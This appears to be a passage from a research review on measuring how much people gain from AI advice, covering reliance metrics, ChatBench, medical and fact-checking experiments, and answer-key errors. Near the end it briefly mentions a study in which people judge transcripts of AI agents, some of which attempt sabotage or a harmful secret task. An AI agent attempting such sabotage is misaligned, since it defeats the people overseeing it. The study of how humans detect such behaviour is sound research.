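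Some researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement, 1 − *h*, to make such comparisons fairer. This would give the woman 60% and the expert about 23%, so a difference would remain. The adjustment doesn't account for the right answers that the expert could lose. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with lower ability gained more from working with a language model, which they attribute partly to the most able people having less room to improve. A larger gain among beginners is therefore weak evidence that they use an assistant better than experts do.

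If the assistant is always right, an answer is correct exactly when it matches the assistant's, so final accuracy equals the agreement rate. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the range of possible accuracies then shrinks to a line, with only one accuracy possible at each agreement rate. Otherwise, the two measures can differ by no more than the assistant's error rate. With a 99% accurate assistant, they are always within one percentage point of each other, so a researcher who reports both learns little more than from either one alone.

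Neither number can then show how people treat wrong advice. With a 99% assistant and independent errors, the woman would get wrong advice that contradicts her right answer on only 6 questions in 1,000. Her gain would be 29.7 points if she rejected all such advice and 29.1 if she accepted all of it. She would have to answer about 8,000 questions to produce 48 such cases, the number in the physician study.

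Liu proposes comparing people's accuracy before and after they see the advice, using only the cases where it is wrong. In the worked example, the woman is right on 6 of the 10 questions that the 90% assistant gets wrong before she sees its advice, and on 3 afterward. Liu recommends also reporting how people do with correct advice, because someone who rejects all advice would look resilient if only the wrong advice were counted. In data from an experiment on judging art, people who were more resilient to wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

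A near-perfect assistant rarely gives wrong advice, so researchers would have to plant some. If they plant a lot, people may notice and become more careful than they would be with the real assistant, but if they plant only a little, they need many participants. They can learn more from each planted error by using it to contradict a first answer that was right, as Jones and colleagues did on the final question of their third experiment.

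## Evidence on accuracy gains with stronger and weaker assistants

The gain formula predicts that a more accurate assistant will bring a larger gain if people adopt its correct and wrong advice as readily as they would a weaker assistant's. Researchers can check this by comparing experiments that used different AIs, but it is better to give people the same questions and randomly assign them a stronger or a weaker assistant.

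### Comparing different experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so that experiments with different scoring could be compared.

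On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Both results depended on which of the two was stronger.

| Better alone | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| The people | +0.46 | +0.46 |

The accuracy gain over people working alone was larger when the AI was stronger, as the formula predicts. However, people also gained from AIs weaker than themselves, which they could not have done by switching at random. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

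One experiment used the same design for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI that was itself right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, where the AI was also right 73% of the time, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. People using the AI were more accurate than the AI only on the bird photographs.

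These experiments differed in their tasks and participants as well as their AIs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the AI's accuracy. Most of the experiments also predate the widespread use of chatbots, and about 85% of the results come from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options.

### The same questions with two models

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared two language models as assistants on the same questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, covering conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics. They randomly assigned each of 650 online workers a subject, a set of 12 questions and a model. The model was either GPT-4o, which was strong at the time, or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and participants saw it labelled only as "AI Chatbot".

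Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned ten cents for every correct answer. Some gave their own answer to each of the nine before opening the chat, while the rest went straight to the chatbot. Participants had to send at least one message per question and could not paste in the question text, so they had to put it in their own words.

Chang and colleagues also asked each model every question 50 times without a user. When the models received the full question and could answer at length, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama, averaged over the subjects. The gap between the models' users was smaller, at 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 for those who answered before consulting it.

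A model's accuracy on individual questions also predicted its users' accuracy poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.45. If users had been as accurate as the model, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even allowing for the small number of answers per question. The model's accuracy correlated even less with how much people improved, at 0.26 or 0.27.

The conversations explain part of this. In only 34% of them did the user ask nearly the original question, get an answer and submit it, which is what a test of the model alone assumes. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of them. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Users had often left out part of the problem or asked something slightly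 different. (Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentages are approximate.)

With Llama, the weaker model, users were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on only 15% and less accurate on 57%. This helps explain why the gap between the models shrank.

### How much of the difference came from the models?

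In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 ChatBench participants who answered each question alone before answering it with a chatbot. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the chatbot. The gain was 8.1 points larger with GPT-4o than with Llama, and the reported figures imply gains of about 25 points with GPT-4o and 17 with Llama.

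Accuracy may have risen more with GPT-4o because its advice was better or because people used its advice better. To separate these two explanations, Kong and colleagues sorted the pairs into the four groups of the worked example, by whether the person and the model were right. For each group, they calculated how often people ended with the right answer, pooling the users of both models. They then calculated what the gains would have been if both models' users had ended with the right answer at these pooled rates, so that only the sizes of the four groups differed between the models.

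Suppose the woman in the worked example gains 24 points with the 90% assistant. She is warier of the 70% assistant and adopts only 14 of its 28 correct answers that contradict hers. She also gives up 9 right answers of her own, so she gains 5 points, 19 fewer than with the first assistant. Across both assistants, she adopts 41 of the 64 correct answers that contradict hers, or 64%. If she adopted them at that rate with each assistant, she would gain about 20 points with the first and 9 with the second. The difference in the assistants' accuracy therefore accounts for about 11 of the 19 points, and her wariness for the other 8.

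In the ChatBench data, this calculation attributes about 93% of the 8.1-point gap to what Kong and colleagues call capability (95% interval: 68% to 148%). The share can exceed 100% because people may use the weaker model's advice better. In that case, the gap would have been wider if they had used both models' advice equally well.

"Capability" in this calculation covers more than the quality of the model. Different people used each model, and the figures imply that the Llama users were about 2.5 points more accurate alone, which left them slightly less to gain. The accuracy of a chatbot's advice also depends on how well people ask their questions. Any difference in how people asked counts as capability in the calculation, and only how they used the answer counts as behaviour.

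Kong and colleagues also tested directly whether people responded differently to the two models, and found no detectable difference (*p* = 0.92). But the test could have missed a real difference, because it had few relevant cases. The published counts imply that GPT-4o's answer was wrong in about 135 pairs, and people ended with the right answer in 51 of them (38%). Llama's was wrong in about 221, and people ended with the right answer in 74 (33%). Given these counts, people might have avoided GPT-4o's errors anywhere from 6 percentage points less often to 15 points more often than Llama's. The range should probably be wider, since each person contributed about seven answers.

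GPT-4o was wrong in only 12% of the pairs, so even handling its errors 15 points better would raise overall accuracy by less than 2 points. The 93% is therefore good evidence that most of the extra gain came from better advice, but weak evidence that people were equally alert to both models' mistakes.

People could also have gained more from GPT-4o. Its answers in these conversations were 88.4% accurate, while the people using it were 85.1% accurate. When they disagreed with it, they chose its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using only the person's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and reached 87.7% accuracy. With Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than people were, perhaps because people could read Llama's reasoning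 and notice when it went wrong.

### Why the two ChatBench analyses differ

Chang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict accuracy with users, while Kong and colleagues found that accuracy explained most of the difference in gains. These findings are compatible because accuracy with users and gains in accuracy are different measures.

Chang and colleagues made predictions for single questions and for subjects, while Kong and colleagues compared two whole assistants. Gains on single questions are hard to predict partly because there were fewer than four pairs of answers per question for each model, so each gain is the difference between two averages of only a few answers.

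Differences between subjects are easier to predict, especially if the prediction accounts for what people already know. The table uses the accuracy figures that Chang and colleagues report for people who answered first. A model's lead is the model's accuracy on its own minus the accuracy of unaided people, in percentage points.

| Subject | GPT-4o's lead | Gain with GPT-4o | Llama's lead | Gain with Llama |
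|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 21 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| High-school mathematics | 44 | 32 | 19 | 19 |
| College mathematics | 45 | 24 | 1 | 8 |
| Conceptual physics | 42 | 29 | 16 | 27 |
| Moral scenarios | −1 | 5 | −30 | −5 |

Across these ten cases, the lead and the gain correlate at about 0.91. Errors in measuring unaided accuracy inflate this correlation slightly, because both the lead and the gain are calculated from it. The lead is still a poor estimate of the gain. With GPT-4o, people gained much less than its lead in mathematics and physics, and with Llama they lost far less on moral scenarios than they would have by copying its answers. Chang and colleagues tested whether users' accuracy equalled the model's, and it usually didn't. But a model's score can differ from users' accuracy and still indicate where people will gain most.

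The two analyses also measured the models' accuracy with different prompts. Chang and colleagues gave the models the full question, whereas Kong and colleagues used the answers the models gave to users. In those conversations, GPT-4o was right 88.4% of the time and Llama 78.7%, a gap of about 10 points instead of 25. The mix of subjects doesn't explain the smaller gap, because with the same mix the full-question scores would be roughly 88% for GPT-4o and 65% for Llama. GPT-4o therefore did about as well in conversations as on the full questions, and Llama did much better.

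One likely reason is the choice of sample. Kong and colleagues dropped 685 pairs, almost a quarter of the total, because the chatbot gave no definite answer. Excluding these pairs makes the advice easy to score, but it leaves out a common way for an accurate model to fail its users. It also weakens the random assignment, because whether a chat produces a definite answer depends on both the model and the user. The difference in gains doesn't seem to depend on the exclusion, though. In the table, which includes those conversations, people gained an average of 20 points with GPT-4o and 12 with Llama.

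Riedl and Weidmann estimated gains of 24 and 16 points from the same dataset, after adjusting for people's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They see no clear advantage for either model because the intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. The 8-point difference is also almost the same as the one Kong and colleagues found.

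Riedl and Weidmann report accuracies of 71% and 39% for the models working alone, much lower than the scores above. Their figures match those from another ChatBench test, in which the models had to reply with a single letter. Models do badly at mathematics when they can't write out their working, so these scores understate how much they could help a user. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people improved even on questions the model could not solve alone, but if they used the single-letter test to identify those questions, the model may have solved some of them in conversation.

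The same can happen even with a fairer test. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations where the user correctly answered a question that the model, when allowed to answer at length, got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the user the correct answer.

### Small gains from accurate assistants

In an experiment on visual puzzles, people gained much less from an AI's advice than its stated accuracy would suggest. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 students to find the missing panel in a pattern and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% before they saw the AI's answer to 49.8% afterwards, a gain of 12.8 points. If the advice had really been 76% accurate, copying all of it would have brought a gain of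 39 points. An explanation of the answer made the students more confident but not more accurate.

However, the advice the students received was probably right less than 76% of the time. That figure is roughly the average of two AIs' scores. One AI was right on 87.9% of a standard set of puzzles, and the other on 10 of the 16 in the experiment. Cohen and colleagues had favoured difficult puzzles. They also ended each half of the experiment once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, which gave disagreements extra weight.

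Percentages in the paper's appendix imply that the AI was right in 108 of those 206 disagreements, or 52%. The students adopted its answer in 70 of those 108 cases, a RAIR of 65%, almost the same as the physicians' 64%. The students ended with the right answer in 103 of the 206 cases, only five fewer than if they had copied the AI every time.

In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them. On hard visual puzzles, people were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, close to the 60% they would have scored by copying its answers. On questions from a law-school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. Each group had only 20 people, but the 24-point difference is large, and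 the AI was equally accurate in both groups. The explanation helped people accept more of the AI's correct answers and reject more of its wrong ones.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), found a larger shortfall. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home.

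| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right action about as often as the fourth group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. The fourth group mostly searched the internet or used their own knowledge, so this comparison measures the benefit of a language model over people's usual sources, rather than an accuracy gain in the usual sense. People with no help might have done worse than the fourth group.

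A more accurate model did not noticeably help people choose the right action either. Working alone, GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. None of the groups using these models differed significantly from the fourth group in how often they chose the right action.

Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they saw the whole description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answer. The formula covers only this last step. A researcher who assumed that the advice was as accurate as the model alone would mistake a shortfall caused by poor questions for poor uptake.

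The scoring exaggerates how much good advice people ignored. It counted a model as correct if any condition it suggested was relevant, but the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were relevant. The conditions people named were relevant 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. This suggests that people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones more than they ignored advice.

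All these models are now old. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or present their suggestions more clearly. A higher score on a medical test would not show that they do, because such scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models in the trial.

### When people respond to a change in accuracy

People may also treat a better assistant's advice differently, as students who received feedback did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. This makes it hard to tell how much of a larger accuracy gain comes from the assistant itself.

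Suppose the woman in the worked example moves from the 70% assistant to the 90% one, notices the improvement and trusts it more. She now adopts 33 of the 36 correct answers that contradict hers, and 5 of the 6 wrong ones. The table shows her accuracy gain in percentage points for each combination of assistant and behaviour.

| | Behaves as before | More trusting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% assistant | 12 | 11 |
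| 90% assistant | 24 | 28 |

Her accuracy gain rises from 12 to 28 points. If she had not changed her behaviour, it would have risen to 24, so one could attribute 12 points of the increase to the assistant and 4 to her. But the same change in behaviour would have lowered her gain by about a point with the old assistant, because the old assistant makes more mistakes for her to accept. One could therefore equally say that the new assistant added 17 points and her new behaviour subtracted 1. Kong and colleagues use pooled rates to avoid choosing between these answers, but pooling is also a convention.

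More trust could also reduce the gain if it led people to stop checking the assistant's answers. The ChatBench participants had little chance to adapt in either direction, because they didn't know which model they were using and answered only nine questions with it. The lack of a detected difference in their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about people who use an assistant every day and gradually learn how good it is.

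Most of the older experiments have the same limitation. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment had 30 questions, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback.

People did better with feedback, measured against whichever was stronger, themselves or the AI. The average was *g* = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, although the interval for the difference just includes zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues suggest that people can use explanations well only if they can find out whether the AI was right.

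This evidence is tentative because only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that made the task easier to learn. But in three studies with data on individual decisions, people came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals about it, and not otherwise. In experiments like these, an accuracy gain averaged over all the questions combines people's early behaviour with what they learned to do later.

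## Separating people's use of advice from the quality of the advice

An accuracy gain combines questions where the assistant was right and its advice could help with questions where it was wrong and its advice could harm. Researchers learn more if they report the change in accuracy separately for each kind of question. To do so, they need to know which advice was right and how well people do on the same questions without it, based on either the answers people give before seeing the advice or the answers of a comparison group that gets none.

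When the woman in the worked example uses the 90% assistant, her accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on the questions the assistant gets right and falls from 60% to 30% on the questions it gets wrong. The table shows these changes, in percentage points, for all three assistants. She follows correct advice at the same rate with each assistant, and likewise wrong advice.

| Assistant's accuracy | Gain where the assistant is right | Gain where the assistant is wrong | Overall gain |
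|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +30 | −30 | +24 |
| 70% | +30 | −30 | +12 |
| 50% | +30 | −30 | 0 |

Only the overall gain changes with the assistant, because it is an average of the other two gains, weighted by how often the assistant is right and wrong. For the first assistant, it is (0.9 × 30) − (0.1 × 30), or 24 points.

Her own knowledge still affects both gains. An expert who gets 90% of the questions right alone can gain at most 10 points where the assistant is right and lose at most 90 where it is wrong. If he took advice at the same rates as she does, he would gain 7.5 points and lose 45. Dividing each change by the largest change possible gives 75% and 50% for both people. These are the rates at which they take correct advice (RAIR) and wrong advice (one minus RSR).

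### Fact-checking with different parts of an AI's output

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) splits accuracy in this way. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. A separate AI model had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

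The researchers focused on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where the model was least confident, because they wanted people to judge these and the model to settle the rest by itself. The model was right on 60.5% of the 280, compared with 87.7% of the full set.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
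| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row.) People who saw the reasoning and verdicts did about 15 points better than unaided people where the model was right, and about 16 points worse where it was wrong. These differences largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy was close to that of people with no help.

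People who saw only search results and quotations did 8 points better than unaided people when the model was right (*p* = 0.009) and 2.5 points better when it was wrong, but only the first difference was significant. Jain and colleagues conclude that this kind of help works when the model is right and does no harm when it is wrong. The claim that it does no harm is less certain. Judging by the standard errors they report for similar comparisons, the true effect when the model is wrong could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10.

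The researchers also hid the model's verdict from this group. Where the model was wrong, the quotations may still have been accurate and useful. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The 64.0% therefore can't show that people resisted wrong answers.

People's accuracy without the assistant also depends on their motivation and practice. Offering unaided workers a bonus for accuracy raised their accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, more than twice the difference that the search results made. A comparison group therefore has to be as motivated as the group with the assistant. In a later round, workers from the same pool had improved so much with practice that search results and quotations no longer gave a detectable benefit, and people who were also shown the model's verdicts and confidence were less accurate than people with no help.

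### Two suggested answers on harder questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of questions, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Forty-six people saw the two answers that the language model GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation. The analysis covers 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model's own answer was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76.

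| | Unaided | With two suggestions | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Model wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two gains as a sign of over-reliance. But Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse than unaided people on the cases the model gets wrong. By that definition there was no over-reliance on average, because people with the suggestions did no worse on those cases, and if anything did slightly better. The difference between the gains is also uncertain. It is about 12 points, but the two intervals imply a range from roughly −2 to 26. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation appears to treat three people's answers to the same question as independent.

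Some of the advice counted as wrong was correct, because the researchers sorted questions by the model's main answer. Participants saw two suggestions, and the second could be correct when the main answer was not. When the main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time, and 22% of those adopted answers were correct. Participants in the unaided group could also search the internet and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

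Both research teams selected questions on which their model had low confidence. This gave them many wrong answers to study, but their results are weak evidence of how people respond when an AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Judging people by hindsight

People can clearly lose accuracy on the questions an assistant gets wrong even when they use its advice well. The woman does best to switch whenever she disagrees with the 90% assistant, unless she has some sign that it is wrong. Without any such sign, she will give up six right answers for wrong ones. A researcher who counts every accepted error as over-reliance will record six failures, even though she could not have done better.

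*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on which of them could be expected to do better. Guo and colleagues provide a way to calculate the second kind.

They have two further objections to judging reliance in hindsight. It treats all mistakes alike, so following the AI when it was almost as likely to be right as the person counts the same as following it when it was very likely to be wrong. It can also lead to contradictory conclusions. When people do better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, they seem to follow it too little. Yet researchers who examine the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed it too much.

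### A baseline and a benchmark

Guo and colleagues compare real people with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker. She sees the question, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks one.

The *baseline* is the score from always keeping the person's answer or always taking the AI's, whichever is higher. The *benchmark* is the score the rational decision-maker can expect if she chooses between the two answers case by case. The gap between them is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers instead of using the better set throughout.

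Suppose cues in the questions reveal who is right whenever the woman and the 90% assistant disagree. Mazes come close to this, because if the AI says a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can check the answer by following the line.

Always following the assistant gives the baseline score of 90. The benchmark is 96, because a perfect chooser fails only on the 4 questions that both the woman and the assistant get wrong. The woman scores 84, which is 12 points below the benchmark.

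To explain the loss, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who switches as often as the real person did. The woman switched 30 times. If she had made all 30 switches on questions where only the assistant was right, she would have scored 54 + 30 + 6, or 90. The 12 points then divide into two parts:

reliance loss = 96 − 90 = 6 points, from switching too seldom

discrimination loss = 90 − 84 = 6 points, from switching on the wrong questions

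Three misplaced switches lost her six points because each one meant two fewer right answers. She gave up a right answer of her own and used up a switch that could have corrected a wrong one.

To compare experiments with different scoring, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark. That gap is also 6 points here, so each loss becomes 1. Each of her two failings therefore lost her as many points as a perfect chooser could have gained over copying the assistant.

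### When the cues are weaker

The division depends heavily on what the rational decision-maker can see. If there are no cues, always following the assistant is best, and the benchmark falls to 90, the same as the baseline. Someone who switched to the assistant's answer in a random 30 of the 42 disagreements would score 81.4 on average.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose the woman's only cue is how certain she feels. She feels certain in 6 of the 42 disagreements and is right in 4 of those 6. The best policy is to keep her answer in those 6 cases and switch in the other 36, which scores 92.

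| What the cues reveal | Benchmark | Best expected score with 30 switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right every time | 96 | 90 | 6 | 6 |
| Only how certain she feels | 92 | 86.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Nothing | 90 | 81.4 | 8.6 | −2.6 |

She gives the same answers and scores 84 in every row. She should switch more whether the cues are perfect or absent, but with perfect cues she should also learn to choose her switches better. With no cues, her negative discrimination loss means that she did better than random switching would on average. She may have noticed a cue that the researcher missed, or she may have been lucky, since picking 30 disagreements at random would do at least as well about one time in five.

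The benchmark also depends on how the woman's errors overlap with the assistant's. Perfect cues would allow a score of 100 if all 10 of the assistant's errors fell on questions that she gets right, but only 90 if they all fell on questions that she gets wrong, because she could never correct the assistant. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove a more general result for people who don't know exactly how good their own information is compared with the AI's. If the AI's errors are negatively correlated with theirs, so that it tends to do well where they do badly, they can find strategies that are guaranteed to improve their expected results.

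*To Rely or Not to Rely?* uses a simpler index, which doesn't require a rational decision-maker. It divides the share of correct advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice that they follow. A score of 1 means people follow both equally often, and the woman scores 0.75/0.50, or 1.5. However, someone who followed 3% of the correct advice and 2% of the wrong advice would also score 1.5, and she would hardly be using the assistant. The two losses would show how much worse she did because of her reluctance.

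### What the framework found in real experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by using the human answers as well as the AI's. Researchers can learn little from such an experiment about how well people combine their own judgement with an AI's, however carefully they measure it.

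Another experiment used questions from a law-school admission test, on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The researchers who ran it suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, a general warning to trust the AI less would do little good, and people would benefit more from help in recognising its errors.

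In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Explanations may help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice when they can use the explanations to check the answer. Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and judged that the explanations allowed such checking in only five. In all five, people with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. Three other results also showed this improvement, but people achieved it with just the AI's answers and confidence figures too. However, Fok and Weld classified the studies after their results had appeared, and whether an explanation lets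 people check an answer is partly a matter of judgement.

### What could an ideal person have known?

The benchmark is the hardest part of the method to estimate. A researcher would ideally find all the cases that look alike to the decision-maker and count how often the AI was right in them, but when each case is a different piece of text, no two look exactly alike.

Guo and colleagues handle this by calculating an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they assume the rational decision-maker could have foreseen the outcome of each unique case. This is the first row of the table above, and it brings back the hindsight they set out to remove. It can overstate discrimination loss by counting people as having missed cues that may not exist. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, estimate how often the AI is right in each group, and check the estimates on data they had set aside.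 Their main results use the upper limit, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

Guo and others later looked for the missing cues directly, in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025). They asked how well a rational decision-maker could do if she saw only the AI's predictions, or only people's decisions. In an experiment on detecting fake videos, the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's unaided decisions provided about 15%, and their decisions with the AI's help only about 30%. They also identified a specific cue, a flickering face, that people could have used better. A cue that people could have noticed is more convincing evidence of poor discrimination than a gap between people and a perfect chooser.

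Participants also need to know what a good decision would be. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) considers an experiment in which researchers don't tell participants how common each outcome is or how their answers will be scored. Even if participants are more accurate with an AI, the researchers can't call the unaided decisions biased, because they are judging those decisions with information they didn't give the participants.

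The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues raises a similar difficulty. They chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed. People still followed the AI more when they could see that the two verdicts agreed, which shows that agreement itself persuades people. But outside the laboratory, agreement between two sources is often a good sign. Unless participants could learn that it didn't indicate accuracy here, relying on it was a sensible habit and poor evidence of bad judgement.

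### Errors in the answer key

Every measure that separates right advice from wrong advice depends on the answer key. A few errors in the key can greatly distort the measure, because there are so few cases where the assistant is wrong and the person is right.

The woman is right and the 90% assistant wrong in only six cases, and she keeps her own answer in three of them. Suppose the answer key wrongly marks the assistant as correct in those three. Her justified refusals would then look like under-reliance, and the only cases left in which she appears to be right and the assistant wrong would be the three where she took its advice. Errors on 3 questions in 100 would raise her measured uptake of wrong advice from 50% to 100%.

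Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three trained raters as their answer key, and found it very accurate in the part they checked. But the 280 sentences that were difficult for their model may well be difficult for raters too. Xu and colleagues included transcripts of AI agents and asked people whether the agents' behaviour was suspicious. In one set, they marked a transcript as innocent if the agent did its ordinary job without completing a harmful secret task, so a participant who called it suspicious after noticing a failed attempt at sabotage would be marked wrong. Only 6 of the 122 questions came from that set, so any effect on the overall result is small.

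Outside the laboratory, the answer key may record something different from what the decision-maker cares about. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) gives the example of judges who use a tool that predicts re-arrest. Young defendants are often re-arrested, so the tool rates them as high-risk, but judges sometimes release them because they consider young people less culpable. If such a defendant is later re-arrested, the judge appears to have rejected correct advice, though she may have been weighing culpability rather than predicting re-arrest. Similarly, a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, while the social workers who use it are more concerned with whether the child is in danger now.

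Decisions can also change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge whether advice was correct. Suppose social workers investigate a family, connect it with support and so prevent abuse. The records then show no harm, and a tool trained on them will rate similar families as low-risk. A social worker who investigates the next such family will seem to under-rely on the tool, even though investigations are the reason these families do well.

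In other cases the outcome never becomes known. Nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have been re-arrested if released, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Guerdan and colleagues note that human decisions look better compared with an AI's once researchers allow for this. They worry that organisations that mistake justified disagreement for under-reliance will pressure staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

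### Planting wrong advice or waiting for it

Researchers also need enough wrong advice. To estimate how often the woman follows wrong advice to within about 10 percentage points, they would need roughly 96 cases in which it contradicts her own right answer. The 90% accurate assistant produces 6 such cases per 100 questions, so they would need about 1,600 questions. If they made half of the advice wrong, they would get 30 cases per 100 questions and need only about 320 questions.

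Researchers can separate people's use of advice from its quality by inventing wrong advice, which also lets them choose which questions it appears on. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used a simulated AI and 15 used a real one. But invented errors may be easier or harder to recognise than those a real assistant makes. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting a real AI's errors and showing them more often than they would naturally occur.

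Either way, the higher error rate changes whether the woman should follow the assistant when they disagree. The 90% accurate assistant is right in 86% of its disagreements with her, but one that is wrong on half the questions is right in only 40%. Always following it would therefore be a good habit in ordinary use but a bad one in the experiment. If researchers tell her that the assistant is 90% accurate, some of the errors she accepts are their fault. If she discovers how often it is wrong, she may become more suspicious than ordinary users are.

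How much planted errors change people's expectations of an assistant probably depends on feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the correct answers were about as likely to follow an adviser that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. Planted errors may therefore have little effect in a short experiment without feedback. People who can check the answers, or who work with the assistant for weeks, are more likely to adjust their expectations.

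Using the assistant's natural errors avoids these problems but requires far more questions. Natural errors also tend to occur on hard questions, which people are less likely to answer correctly on their own, so there are fewer correct answers that wrong advice could change.

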